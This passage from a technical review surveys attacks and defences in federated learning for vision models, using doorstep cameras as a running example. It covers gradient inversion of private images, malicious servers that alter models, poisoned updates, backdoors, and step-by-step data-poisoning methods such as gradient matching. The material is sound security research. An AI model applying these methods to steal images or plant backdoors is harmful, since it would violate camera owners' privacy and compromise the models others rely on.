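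*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna et al., November 2026) attacks vision transformers adapted with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only small added matrices. LoRA suits devices with little memory and bandwidth. The client shares far fewer numbers, and reconstructed images tend to have their patches in the wrong places. In the attack, the server prescribes a model with trainable positional embeddings in every block. These encode where each patch belongs, and their gradients reveal the layout of the image.

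The extra embeddings raised PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 dB and SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79 in tests with an image generator and one 32 × 32 image per batch. The generator helps most when its training images resemble the client's, but the generator alone doesn't explain the result. The embeddings still raised PSNR from 11.3 to 22.1 dB on handwritten characters when the generator had been trained on ordinary colour photographs.

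### Why the results disagree

| Study | Images per batch | Local steps | Extra help for the attacker | Server | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | 1, or 16 for ResNet18 | 1 | Smoothness prior, known labels, normalisation statistics | Leaves the model alone | Most current models resist |
| Fan and colleagues | 16–64 | 1–12 | Smoothness prior, preference for sparse activations | Leaves the model alone | 13.6–23.4 dB |
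| Zhu and colleagues | 1–32 | 1–3 | Smoothness prior | Leaves the model alone | 47.7 dB at best, with little advantage from batch size 16 |
| Badiya and colleagues | 1–32 | 1–8 | Image generator, known labels | Prescribes extra embeddings | 25.9 dB for one image, 13.7 dB for 16 |

Different assumptions explain part of the disagreement. Badiya and colleagues use a learned prior and choose the architecture, both of which Valadi and colleagues rule out. Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it discloses the architecture and the clients get a model that works well. That label seems generous, since the server chooses the architecture partly for what it leaks. The best results from Zhu and colleagues depend on single-image batches, which real clients seldom use.

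Fan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the negative ones. They assume larger batches and more local steps than Valadi and colleagues, which should make their attack weaker. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of target networks. Most of their experiments use ResNet10, and a vision transformer leaked less (15.6 dB, compared with 17.7 dB for ResNet10 at batch size 32). Fan and colleagues' evaluation protocol covers eight factors, but not the mode of batch normalisation, which decided several outcomes for Valadi and colleagues.

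The two papers also disagree about why attacks fail. Fan and colleagues think the search fails. They added random noise of up to 16/255 to each pixel of an image and found that its gradient moved by less than 0.1. An older attack had stalled at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, so it had failed to find any image with a matching gradient, rather than finding a wrong image that matched. Valadi and colleagues think the gradients don't expose the image in a form that matching can extract. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, their probe did find a direction towards the target, but the final image was only as good as the one the search started from.

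Each explanation could be right for different networks. Fan and colleagues ran their noise test on a small network of fully connected layers, where the theorem by Geiping and colleagues nearly guarantees a unique solution. With YOLOv8-nano, a solution can exist but be almost undetectable, because single-precision arithmetic can't register differences of 10⁻¹⁰ in a number close to 1.

When Zhu and colleagues ran FedLeak in their own set-up, they got only 11.9 dB on ImageNet with a single image per batch, far below the 20.1 dB that Fan and colleagues reported for batches of 16. The random starting weights may explain some of the gap, because Zhu and colleagues used a type that makes gradients sparser and, in their tests, harder to invert. But Fan and colleagues had found randomly initialised networks easier to attack than pre-trained ones. The attack's success evidently depends on details that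 neither a camera's owner nor a regulator would normally know.

### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can modify a model to make it leak images, and Du and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The server can insert a very large fully connected layer at the front of the network, so that the division trick works directly on pixels. It can also keep the architecture and change the weights so that each unit responds to as few images as possible, which lets plain division work again.

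Earlier versions of this attack recovered about half of a batch of 100. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to continue from there by using each recovered image to isolate others. Suppose that only image A activates the first unit, A and B activate the second, and A, B and C activate the third. The server recovers a candidate for A by division, runs it through its own copy of the model, and tries every label until one reproduces the observed gradient. If none does, the candidate is a blend of images and the server discards it. If one does, the server subtracts A's contribution from every unit, which leaves B alone on the second. It can then recover and subtract B in the same way, which leaves C alone on the third.

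They recovered more than 90% of the images in batches of several hundred on many datasets by adjusting the first layer's biases to encourage such chains. Even a passive server recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128. But they tested a network with two fully connected layers, and the method needs the first layer to be fully connected. To attack the convolutional networks on most cameras, a server would have to insert such a layer.

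*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) presents another analytic method, which uses prior knowledge of the subspace that a fully connected layer's inputs occupy. Bouros and Liavas found that the attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size, because a moderate overestimate generally did no harm.

Du and colleagues consider malicious servers unrealistic because clients could easily notice an oversized layer or wholesale changes to the weights. Valadi and colleagues cite other work in which clients detected such changes from the model or its gradients. Some attacks are harder to notice. Scale-MIA, which Gong and colleagues mention, exploits a fully connected layer that the model already has, and Badiya and colleagues' positional embeddings look like an ordinary improvement.

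Detection also requires someone to run the check. The company that runs the doorstep camera's server also writes the software that would do the checking, so a check could protect owners against an intruder on the server, but hardly against the company itself.

### Attacks by another client

A client normally sees only the global model, but it can subtract one round's weights from the next to get the combined update of all participants. *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses this update. The malicious client first sends updates that raise the model's loss on one class. When honest clients next train on images of that class, their gradients are unusually large and dominate the combined update, which the attacker then inverts. Wei and colleagues also disguised the malicious updates well enough to pass several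 aggregation rules designed to reject them.

A hacked camera in one house could therefore try to reconstruct images from a camera in another without access to the server. It would still have to work from a mixture of many clients' images, so the attack should be easiest when few cameras take part or few hold images of the targeted class.

### Effects on accuracy

Passive gradient inversion doesn't affect the model's predictions or accuracy, because the attacker works on a copy of the update and changes no weights. Accuracy can fall only if someone alters the model to increase leakage or if defences interfere with training.

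Altering the model doesn't necessarily reduce its accuracy. With the extra positional embeddings, accuracy was 97.8% on small colour images and 85.0% on car models, compared with 97.7% and 84.4% for the standard transformer, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement. Cruder alterations can do severe damage. When Badiya and colleagues let clients keep training a model with weights crafted by another attack, PEFTLeak, both the model's accuracy and the quality of the stolen images collapsed. The client-side attack also has to make the model worse on the class it targets, at least temporarily.

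### Differential privacy and other noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence what a client or server releases. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by clipping each gradient to a maximum length C and adding Gaussian noise. A smaller ε requires more noise.

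Fan and colleagues used C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for which their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8/ε, or 0.048 per weight at ε = 100. In a network with 4.9 million weights, the noise on a single gradient would then have a total length of about 106, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Averaging over many images and clients cancels part of the noise, but often not enough to preserve accuracy.

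They combined this noise with Soteria, a defence that perturbs selected parts of the gradient. FedLeak still recovered some content at ε = 1,000, and the images disappeared completely only at ε = 100 or below. Even ε = 100 gives almost no formal guarantee, because its bound is a factor of e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The protection at that level was observed against only one attack, and a better attack might undo it. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, by Meng, Huang and colleagues, describes one such attempt, which uses an image generator to invert gradients that contain noise.

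Defences greatly reduce accuracy on difficult images. Fan and colleagues cite a ResNet18 that reached only about 10% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 71. In their own tests on tissue images with one local step, the undefended model was about 90% accurate. They considered a reconstruction meaningless below 10 dB. Quantising the gradients was the only defence that pushed reconstructions below that threshold, but it reduced accuracy to about 10%, while random guessing would give 20% if the five classes are equally common.

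With twelve local steps, the model was about 85% accurate before any defence, and pushing PSNR down to 10 dB reduced accuracy to around 50%. The extra local steps gave the best trade-off between privacy and accuracy in the experiment, lowering PSNR from about 18 to 13.5 dB without any noise while reducing accuracy by about five percentage points.

Badiya and colleagues measured how clipping and noise affect their attack. Clipping alone reduced SSIM only from 0.79 to 0.77. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced it to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 reduced it to 0.03. Stronger noise also lowered the model's accuracy.

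Du and colleagues report that simple processing, such as quantising the gradients, stopped the attacks they tested without harming accuracy. This contradicts Fan and colleagues, probably because the two studies used different attacks and data. A defence can seem to involve little loss of accuracy if it is only tested against a weak attack.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation adds no lasting noise, so in principle it does not reduce accuracy. In its basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose that cameras A, B and C have to send 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03. A and B share the mask 5, A and C share −2, and B and C share 7, with the first camera in each pair adding the mask. A sends 0.02 + 5 − 2 = 3.02, B sends −0.01 − 5 + 7 = 1.99, and C sends 0.03 + 2 − 7 = −4.97. Each number on its own is of no use to the server, but the three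 add up to 0.04, the sum of the original values.

The server can still try to invert the sum, so for an attacker secure aggregation works much like a larger batch. In experiments by Badiya and colleagues, an attack on four clients holding four images each, with secure aggregation, reached 13.5 dB and an SSIM of 0.247. This was close to the 13.7 dB and 0.244 reached against one client with a batch of 16 and no secure aggregation. With one image per client, SSIM across the four clients was still 0.59, so secure aggregation offers little protection to a handful of clients with very small batches.

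The protection improves quickly with more images per client. Fan and colleagues gave each client 192 images per round and found that two clients sharply weakened FedLeak and three defeated it. The protection took about 700 seconds of computing time per client per round, compared with 2.6 seconds for the training itself, which alone could rule it out on a battery-powered camera.

A malicious server can also try to get around the masks used in secure aggregation. In the LOKI attack, the server sends each client a differently configured model so that the clients' weight gradients don't mix in the sum. Secure aggregation therefore protects much better against a curious server than against one that chooses the model each camera trains.

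### Noise combined with robust aggregation

Defences against poisoning can weaken the protection that noise gives a client against other clients. Suppose that n clients each add independent noise with standard deviation σ to their updates. In a plain average, each client's gradient is scaled down to 1/n of its size, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to σ/√n. But some robust aggregation rules select a single update close to the others and discard the rest. The selected client's gradient then reaches the global model at full size, with noise of standard deviation σ.

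When the server selects one client's update instead of averaging all n, a curious client that compares successive global models gets a signal-to-noise ratio √n times higher, or about 3.2 times higher with ten clients. The other clients' images also no longer blend into the update. An operator who sets the noise level for plain averaging, and later adds such a selection rule to stop poisoning, would expose the selected client more than planned. Rules that average most of the updates should raise the risk much less.

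## Experiments on poisoned updates in federated training

The server can limit how far a few malicious updates move the global model by combining updates with a robust aggregation rule instead of a plain average. Researchers test these rules against both availability attacks and backdoors, and a rule can do well against one and badly against the other.

### Early attacks

Gradient reversal is one of the simplest availability attacks. Its effect builds up over many rounds because the attacker flips a fresh update each time. For example, suppose ten clients train a single weight w with the loss ½w², and each computes the same gradient, w. With a learning rate of 0.1, honest training multiplies w by 0.9 every round, moving it towards the best value, 0. If one client flips its update, the factor becomes 0.92, and the model needs about 63 rounds to make the progress it would have made in 50. If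 that client also multiplies its flipped update by 10, the factor becomes 1.01 and the weight slowly drifts away from 0.

A server can easily spot an update ten times longer than the others, so later attackers looked for harmful updates that the server would accept. Fang and colleagues published one such attack in 2020. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each weight, moves every weight the opposite way by an amount λ, and searches for a λ at which the server's rule accepts the update.

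In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced the Min-Max attack. The attacker starts from the average honest update and pushes it in a harmful direction until its distance from the farthest honest update equals the largest distance between any two honest updates.

The classic backdoor attack is Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement, which scales up an update so that it survives averaging. They also added a term to the attacker's training loss that penalises unusual-looking updates. *CARVY-FL* (2026) still treats model replacement as the main threat, on the grounds that attacks that preserve accuracy are harder to detect.

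### Median, trimmed mean and Krum with five clients

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as typical robust rules. Suppose four honest clients propose changes of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 for one weight, and a malicious fifth client sends −6. The plain average is −0.4, so the weight moves the wrong way.

1. The median rule sorts the five values and takes the middle one, 0.9.
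2. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, −6 and 1.4, and averages the rest to get 0.87.
3. Krum gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. With n clients, of which f may be malicious, it counts n − f − 2 neighbours, or two in this case. The score of 0.9 is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 1.4 are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.41, and the score of −6 is 92.5. Krum therefore keeps 0.9.

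The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately. Krum measures the distance between updates across all the weights at once, and keeps or rejects whole updates. Multi-Krum, a variant, keeps several updates and averages them.

All three rules stop the crude attack, but the malicious client can instead send a value inside the honest range.

| Fifth client sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
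|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| −6 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The attacker's value of 0.71 has the lowest Krum score (0.036) because it is close to the honest 0.7 and not far from 0.9. Krum therefore discards all four honest updates and applies the attacker's. The weight moves in the right direction, but 29% less than it should, and the attacker can repeat this every round.

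The problem gets worse with more weights. If honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ on each of d weights, two honest updates are about σ√(2d) apart, while the average honest update is only about σ√d from each of them. An attacker who uses Min-Max can start from that average and shift it by about σ√d before the result stands out, which is enough to change every weight by a full standard deviation. The attacker's deviations all serve the same purpose, so they don't cancel out as random honest deviations largely do.

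### Comparisons on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 attacks and 17 defences. One task was to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated 20 clients, apparently with four malicious ones. In the runs below, each client took one training step per round. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 74.7% across the defences when clients had similar data and 63.0% when their mix of classes differed.

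| Rule | Clean accuracy under availability attacks, similar data | The same, differing data | Attack success rate of targeted attacks, similar data | The same, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.4% | 51.1% | 72.2% | 62.0% |
| Median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6% | 56.1% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
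| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 12.3% | 17.7% |

Most of the targeted attacks are backdoors, and some alter only the training images. FLTrust and the median protected clean accuracy well but let through about half of the images from targeted attacks. Krum stopped most of these attacks but protected accuracy less well. An operator who chose a rule by clean accuracy alone would probably pick FLTrust and remain exposed to backdoors.

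FLTrust requires the server to hold a small clean dataset. The server computes its own update on this data, ignores client updates that point away from it, and gives the others more weight the more closely they align with it. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens those longer than the median, and adds noise.

The simple attacks were surprisingly effective. When clients held similar data, gradient reversal lowered the average accuracy across defences from 74.7% to 57.8%, and random noise lowered it to 52.1%, while Min-Max lowered it only to 67.1%. An attack called "A Little Is Enough", which shifts each weight by a multiple of its standard deviation, had almost no effect. With four attackers among 20 clients, its formula limits the shift to about 0.16 standard deviations, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to this small value.

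In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) choose the size of the gradient reversal more carefully. Each malicious client computes an honest update and subtracts a vector that points in the same direction. If that vector is longer than the honest update, the result points backwards. The client chooses the length from past changes in the global model, which it can see without contacting other attackers. The experiments used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. The honest clients had similar data.

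| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Under XFED | Under the 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Median | 82.4% | 56.3% | 47.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 29.2% | 28.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 59.6% | 69.0% |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 71.4% | Not tested |

XFED reduced the model to random guessing when the server used plain averaging. The older attack still did more damage when the server used the median or the trimmed mean, but it had the advantage of access to the server's aggregation rule and the updates of every compromised client.

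FLTrust also held up best in this comparison. Mouri and colleagues object that a server in federated learning should not store client data. This objection hardly applies to the doorstep-camera company, which already has images from central training, but FLTrust would need those images to resemble what the cameras record.

Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, used low light instead of an added patch to trigger a backdoor in video surveillance. They divided 1,900 surveillance videos, half of them showing crimes or other incidents, among four simulated agencies. One agency was malicious and labelled its own dark incident videos as normal. It then kept only its changes to the weights that training alters least, multiplied those changes by 1.5 and sent them.

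When the malicious agency attacked intermittently, clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.7%, which is within the normal fluctuation of 2–3%. At the peak, the model classified 56.7% of dark incident videos as normal. Attacking continuously raised that peak to 77.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5%, which an operator might notice. Both peak figures include incidents that an unpoisoned model would also have missed. The server used plain averaging. The clients trained only on features from a fixed, pre-trained video network, so the result may not carry over to a camera that trains its whole model.

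### Attackers who know the defence

A backdoor attacker who knows the server's rule can do much better than the averages for Krum and FLAME suggest. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, explain this using the distance δ between the expected malicious update and the expected honest one. Rules that reject or limit outliers work when δ is above some value δ₁. Brief retraining on clean images works when δ is below some value δ₂, because it can erase a weak backdoor without ruining the model. A defence that uses only one method lets the attacker choose a δ it can't handle. Combining them leaves a gap only if δ₂ is smaller than δ₁.

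In this test, the attacker knew the server's rule, the rule's settings and every honest update before sending its own. If the server limits the length of updates, the attacker scales its update to exactly the maximum length. If the server uses Krum, the attacker searches along the line from the average honest update to the ideal malicious one and sends the farthest point that Krum would still select. The table shows results for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

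| Defence | Malicious clients out of 20 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Limit on length | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Multi-Metrics (outlier detection) | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| Krum with clean retraining | 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME with clean retraining | 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics with clean retraining | 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

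A length limit therefore does not prevent a backdoor, even with a single attacker. The combined defences are an improvement, but Fenaux and colleagues call them "undefeated" partly because they count an attack as successful only if its success rate is above 50%. A camera that misses more than a third of the people wearing a yellow square is not secure. The retraining also needs about 2,000 clean images on the server, and clean accuracy was five to ten percentage points lower than the 84.6% of an undefended model with eight attackers.

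They designed their attack on the combined defences to get past the aggregation rule but not to survive the retraining. They argue that an attack optimal against the rule must also be optimal against the combination, because it already uses the largest δ the rule allows. But two updates at the same distance can point in different directions, and one may survive retraining better than the other. An attacker who optimised for both stages might do better, and the claim that some combination stops every backdoor is still a conjecture.

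### How many clients can an attacker control?

The attackers in these simulations control between 5% and 40% of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such shares are unrealistic for large systems. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients. Phones cost about $25 each to buy, and the attacker would then have to break into them and avoid detection. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.01% of clients for attackers who rewrite updates and 0.1% for those who only poison the data.

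If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server randomly picks 50 clients per round, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. At that share, rewritten updates lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% under plain averaging. Poisoned data lowered it to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients were malicious. With robust aggregation rules, including a simple limit on the length of updates, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

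These results depend on some favourable choices. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that later collapsed could still score well. They selected at most 50 clients per round, although they note that production systems may select up to 5,000. With 5,000 clients per round and the same 0.01% of clients compromised, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker, and under plain averaging one sufficiently large update can ruin the model. The paper is also inconsistent about handwritten characters, where the drop in accuracy from rewritten updates is ten percentage points in the introduction and about two in the results section.

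More importantly, the study covers only availability attacks, so it isn't evidence that a length limit would stop a backdoor. *DOPA* (2025) reports that a single malicious client kept the attack success rate close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds, against several common defences. But one client in a small simulation is a much larger share of the participants than one phone among a billion.

Other studies support the objection. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), which did not study images, found that data poisoning by up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect on accuracy. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) found smaller effects when the server selected only some of the clients each round, though with 10% malicious clients its attack still got past all the defences it tested.

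Some replies try to show that attackers can control a larger share of clients more cheaply. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), whose last author also worked on the original objection, distinguishes real devices under an attacker's control from fake clients that run in software. One computer can imitate many phones if the service doesn't check that its clients are real. The paper also proposes a combined attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to make the fake clients' updates more effective. It suggests this might happen with surveillance cameras and routers, for example, because criminals already sell access to hacked ones.

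Mouri and colleagues point out that malware could spread to many devices and poison each one's updates without further communication. This would make a large attack easier to coordinate, but the attacker would still have to infect the devices, and the main tests in their paper still assume that 20% of clients are malicious. *BadSampler* (2024) instead presents an attack designed for the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

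Defence researchers have mostly kept the older assumption. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) allows any share of malicious clients below half and calls this standard. This is reasonable for testing a defence, since one that survives 40% malicious clients should also cope with fewer, but less so for showing that an attack is a practical danger.

The share of doorstep cameras to assume are compromised depends on the system. If the cameras all run the same firmware, a single flaw could expose most of them, but signed software and hardware checks could keep the share close to zero. In a small federation, one malicious client can be a large share of the total, as in the surveillance experiment, where a single agency makes up 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because organisations that train together usually have contracts and professionally maintained systems.

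### When honest clients have different data

Honest updates vary more when clients have different data, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from them. Suppose the four honest clients now propose −0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, an average of 0.15. A malicious client sends −0.4, which is within the honest range. The median becomes −0.1, the trimmed mean becomes −0.07, and Krum selects the malicious −0.4. All three rules move the weight in the wrong direction, while the plain average, 0.04, moves it slightly in the right direction.

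Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, under availability attacks on clients with differing data, Krum reached 43.9% accuracy and plain averaging reached 51.1%. When the data differed, the damage measured across all the defences grew from 7.6 to 13.1 percentage points for Min-Max and from 21.4 to 33.9 points for the attack by Fang and colleagues.

Krum also loses accuracy when there is no attacker, because it discards most of what the clients have learned. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, with 1,000 clients holding different CIFAR-10 data, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and plain averaging reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, avoided most of this loss and reached 86.2%.

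Stricter outlier detection can reject honest updates from devices with unusual data. For example, a camera overlooking a farmyard may be the only one that regularly records horses. If the server rejects its updates, the model will be worse at recognising horses. *FedSurrogate* (2026) therefore makes a low false-alarm rate one of its main goals.

The evidence on backdoors is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent trend when comparing similar and differing data across clients. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, differing data reduced the number of attackers needed to defeat Multi-Metrics from four to two, but increased the number needed to defeat FLAME from two to four. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) relates the minimum number of attackers to the angles between honest and malicious gradients. When honest gradients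 point in many directions, they partly cancel, so a few malicious clients whose gradients align can have more influence.

### How long a backdoor lasts

After the malicious clients leave, honest training can gradually overwrite a backdoor, but only if it changes the weights the backdoor depends on. In the two-pixel model, if the first pixel is black in every honest image, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so a malicious weight of 2 on that pixel stays at 2 however long honest training runs. The Neurotoxin attack uses this idea in large networks by changing only the weights that honest clients rarely update. The surveillance attack uses the same method.

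*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) defines a backdoor's 50%-lifespan as the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the attack success rate exceeds 50%. Published lifespans vary widely. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked from round 2,000 to round 2,100 of training, with no defence in place. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. Training ended at round 3,000, so the experiment doesn't show when the backdoor would have faded.

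Robust aggregation doesn't necessarily shorten a backdoor's lifespan. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested a backdoor on CIFAR-10, with data that differed between clients and FLAME as the defence. The attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left. The backdoor's success rate stayed high afterwards, while the success rates of backdoors planted with BadNets and Neurotoxin gradually declined. Once only honest clients remain, an aggregation rule has no malicious updates to reject, and the backdoor is already in the global model.

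A stronger backdoor can fade sooner than a weaker one. In one surveillance setting, Kaur and colleagues found that the backdoor from continuous attacks settled below a 25% success rate after 53 rounds, while the one from intermittent attacks took 250 rounds. Across all their settings with plain averaging, intermittent attacks kept the success rate above 25% for an average of 336 rounds.

Lachnit and Karame argue that some published attacks look more durable than they are because of how researchers configure the honest clients. In the original test of the A3FL attack, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began, which left them less able to overwrite the backdoor. Keeping the learning rate constant cut the backdoor's 50%-lifespan by up to 79%, but clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. When Lachnit and Karame tuned the honest clients' settings more carefully, without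 adding any other defence, they cut the lifespan by up to 98.6% and clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

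## Experiments on poisoned training images

An attacker who cannot rewrite a client's updates may still be able to add or alter training images or labels. The poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker has added or altered. Attackers can mislabel these images or use them to plant a trigger, change the prediction for one target image, or lower overall accuracy.

### Wrong labels

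The simplest attack changes only the labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Their three classifiers were not neural networks, so the results are only a rough guide to vision models on cameras.

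With 20% of the digit labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90% to 83%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. Random errors partly cancel out, so an attacker who flips labels at random has to flip many of them.

Choosing the poisoned examples carefully does more damage. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi trained a small network to classify points in a square, then gave one point the wrong label and repeated it until it made up 10% of the data. With the most damaging choice of point, a single training step brought accuracy close to random guessing.

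### A trigger patch with a changed label

Khan and Abusaqer also tested the BadNets method. They put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the images and relabelled those images as class 0. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every test. Accuracy on ordinary digits never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points.

Labelling images that contain the square as class 0 works better than flipping labels at random because the false labels are all the same. The square predicts class 0 perfectly, so the model lowers its training loss by learning to associate the two. A linear classifier only has to change the weights of nine corner pixels, which are almost always black in handwritten digits, so its other predictions hardly change.

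BadNets did more unintended damage to the small networks used in phones. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) gives BadNets results for two mobile networks, MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile, and two larger ones.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.1% | 57.7% | 88.9% |
| NASNetMobile | 71.2% | 59.7% | 95.4% |
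| ResNet50 | 68.1% | 63.8% | 91.3% |
| VGG16 | 64.3% | 58.5% | 92.1% |

The mobile networks lost more than ten points of accuracy and the larger ones lost four to six, possibly because a small network has less spare capacity for a second task. A company that knew what accuracy to expect would notice a ten-point loss.

Quantisation doesn't reliably remove a backdoor of this kind. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a 32-bit model with a white-square trigger had a clean accuracy of about 83% and an attack success rate of 94.9%. Cutting the weights to four bits lowered clean accuracy to about 76%, but the model still responded to the square.

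### Correctly labelled images that change one prediction

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) poisoned training images without adding a white square or a false label, which someone checking the images by eye could find. They imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe, but can make only faint changes to a few training images. In one demonstration, slightly altered photographs of labradors, all correctly labelled, caused a newly trained network to misclassify one particular photograph of an otter.

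If the attacker could add the otter photograph with the label "labrador", ordinary training would teach the network that mistake. The attacker can't do that, but can alter the labrador photographs so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled otter's. This is gradient matching:

1. The attacker takes a network that someone has already trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed.
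2. The attacker computes the gradient that the target image would produce with the false label.
3. The attacker picks some training images that really belong to the false class and adds small random changes.
4. Over 250 steps, the attacker adjusts these changes to minimise one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. No pixel may move further than a set limit from its original value.
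5. The attacker repeats the search from eight random starts and keeps the best result.

The search resembles the one used to reconstruct private images, which Geiping had also studied that year. But here the attacker wants an image whose gradient is close to a target gradient, and doesn't need to recover anyone's photograph.

In the two-pixel model, suppose the target is image A, (0.2, 0.8), whose true label is +1. With the false label −1, its gradient is (0.14, 0.56) for the weights and 0.7 for the bias. Image B, (0.6, 0.4), is correctly labelled −1, and the attacker may change each of its pixels by up to 0.1. The attacker wants B's gradient to align with A's false-label gradient, and the cosine between them is 0.90 for the original B. Changing B to (0.5, 0.5) raises the cosine to 0.94, so a training step of the same length pushes the output for A further towards −1. The attacker can only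 do this here by making B look more like A. In a deep network with millions of weights, changes that people overlook can be enough.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step lowers the loss on the false prediction. But the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, and the victim starts training from different ones, so the proof doesn't establish that the alignment lasts. The researchers measured the alignment and found that it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative during training on clean data.

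On ImageNet, the attack altered 0.05% of the training images, about 640 photographs, by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. It succeeded on 80% of newly trained ResNet-18 networks. Preparing the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

Results were weaker on a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 1% of the images altered by the same amount. Images prepared with a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against that network, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. Preparing them with two copies of each network raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. It helps the attacker to know roughly which network the victim will train, but preparing images with several likely networks can make up for not knowing.

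Random cropping and flipping, which developers use routinely, also disrupt the faint changes. In one test, they cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it rose back to 91% when the attacker applied the same transformations while preparing the images.

All these figures were measured on a fixed target photograph. A scanner or doorstep camera would capture the target at varying angles and in varying light, so the success rate could well be lower.

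### Images designed to ruin training

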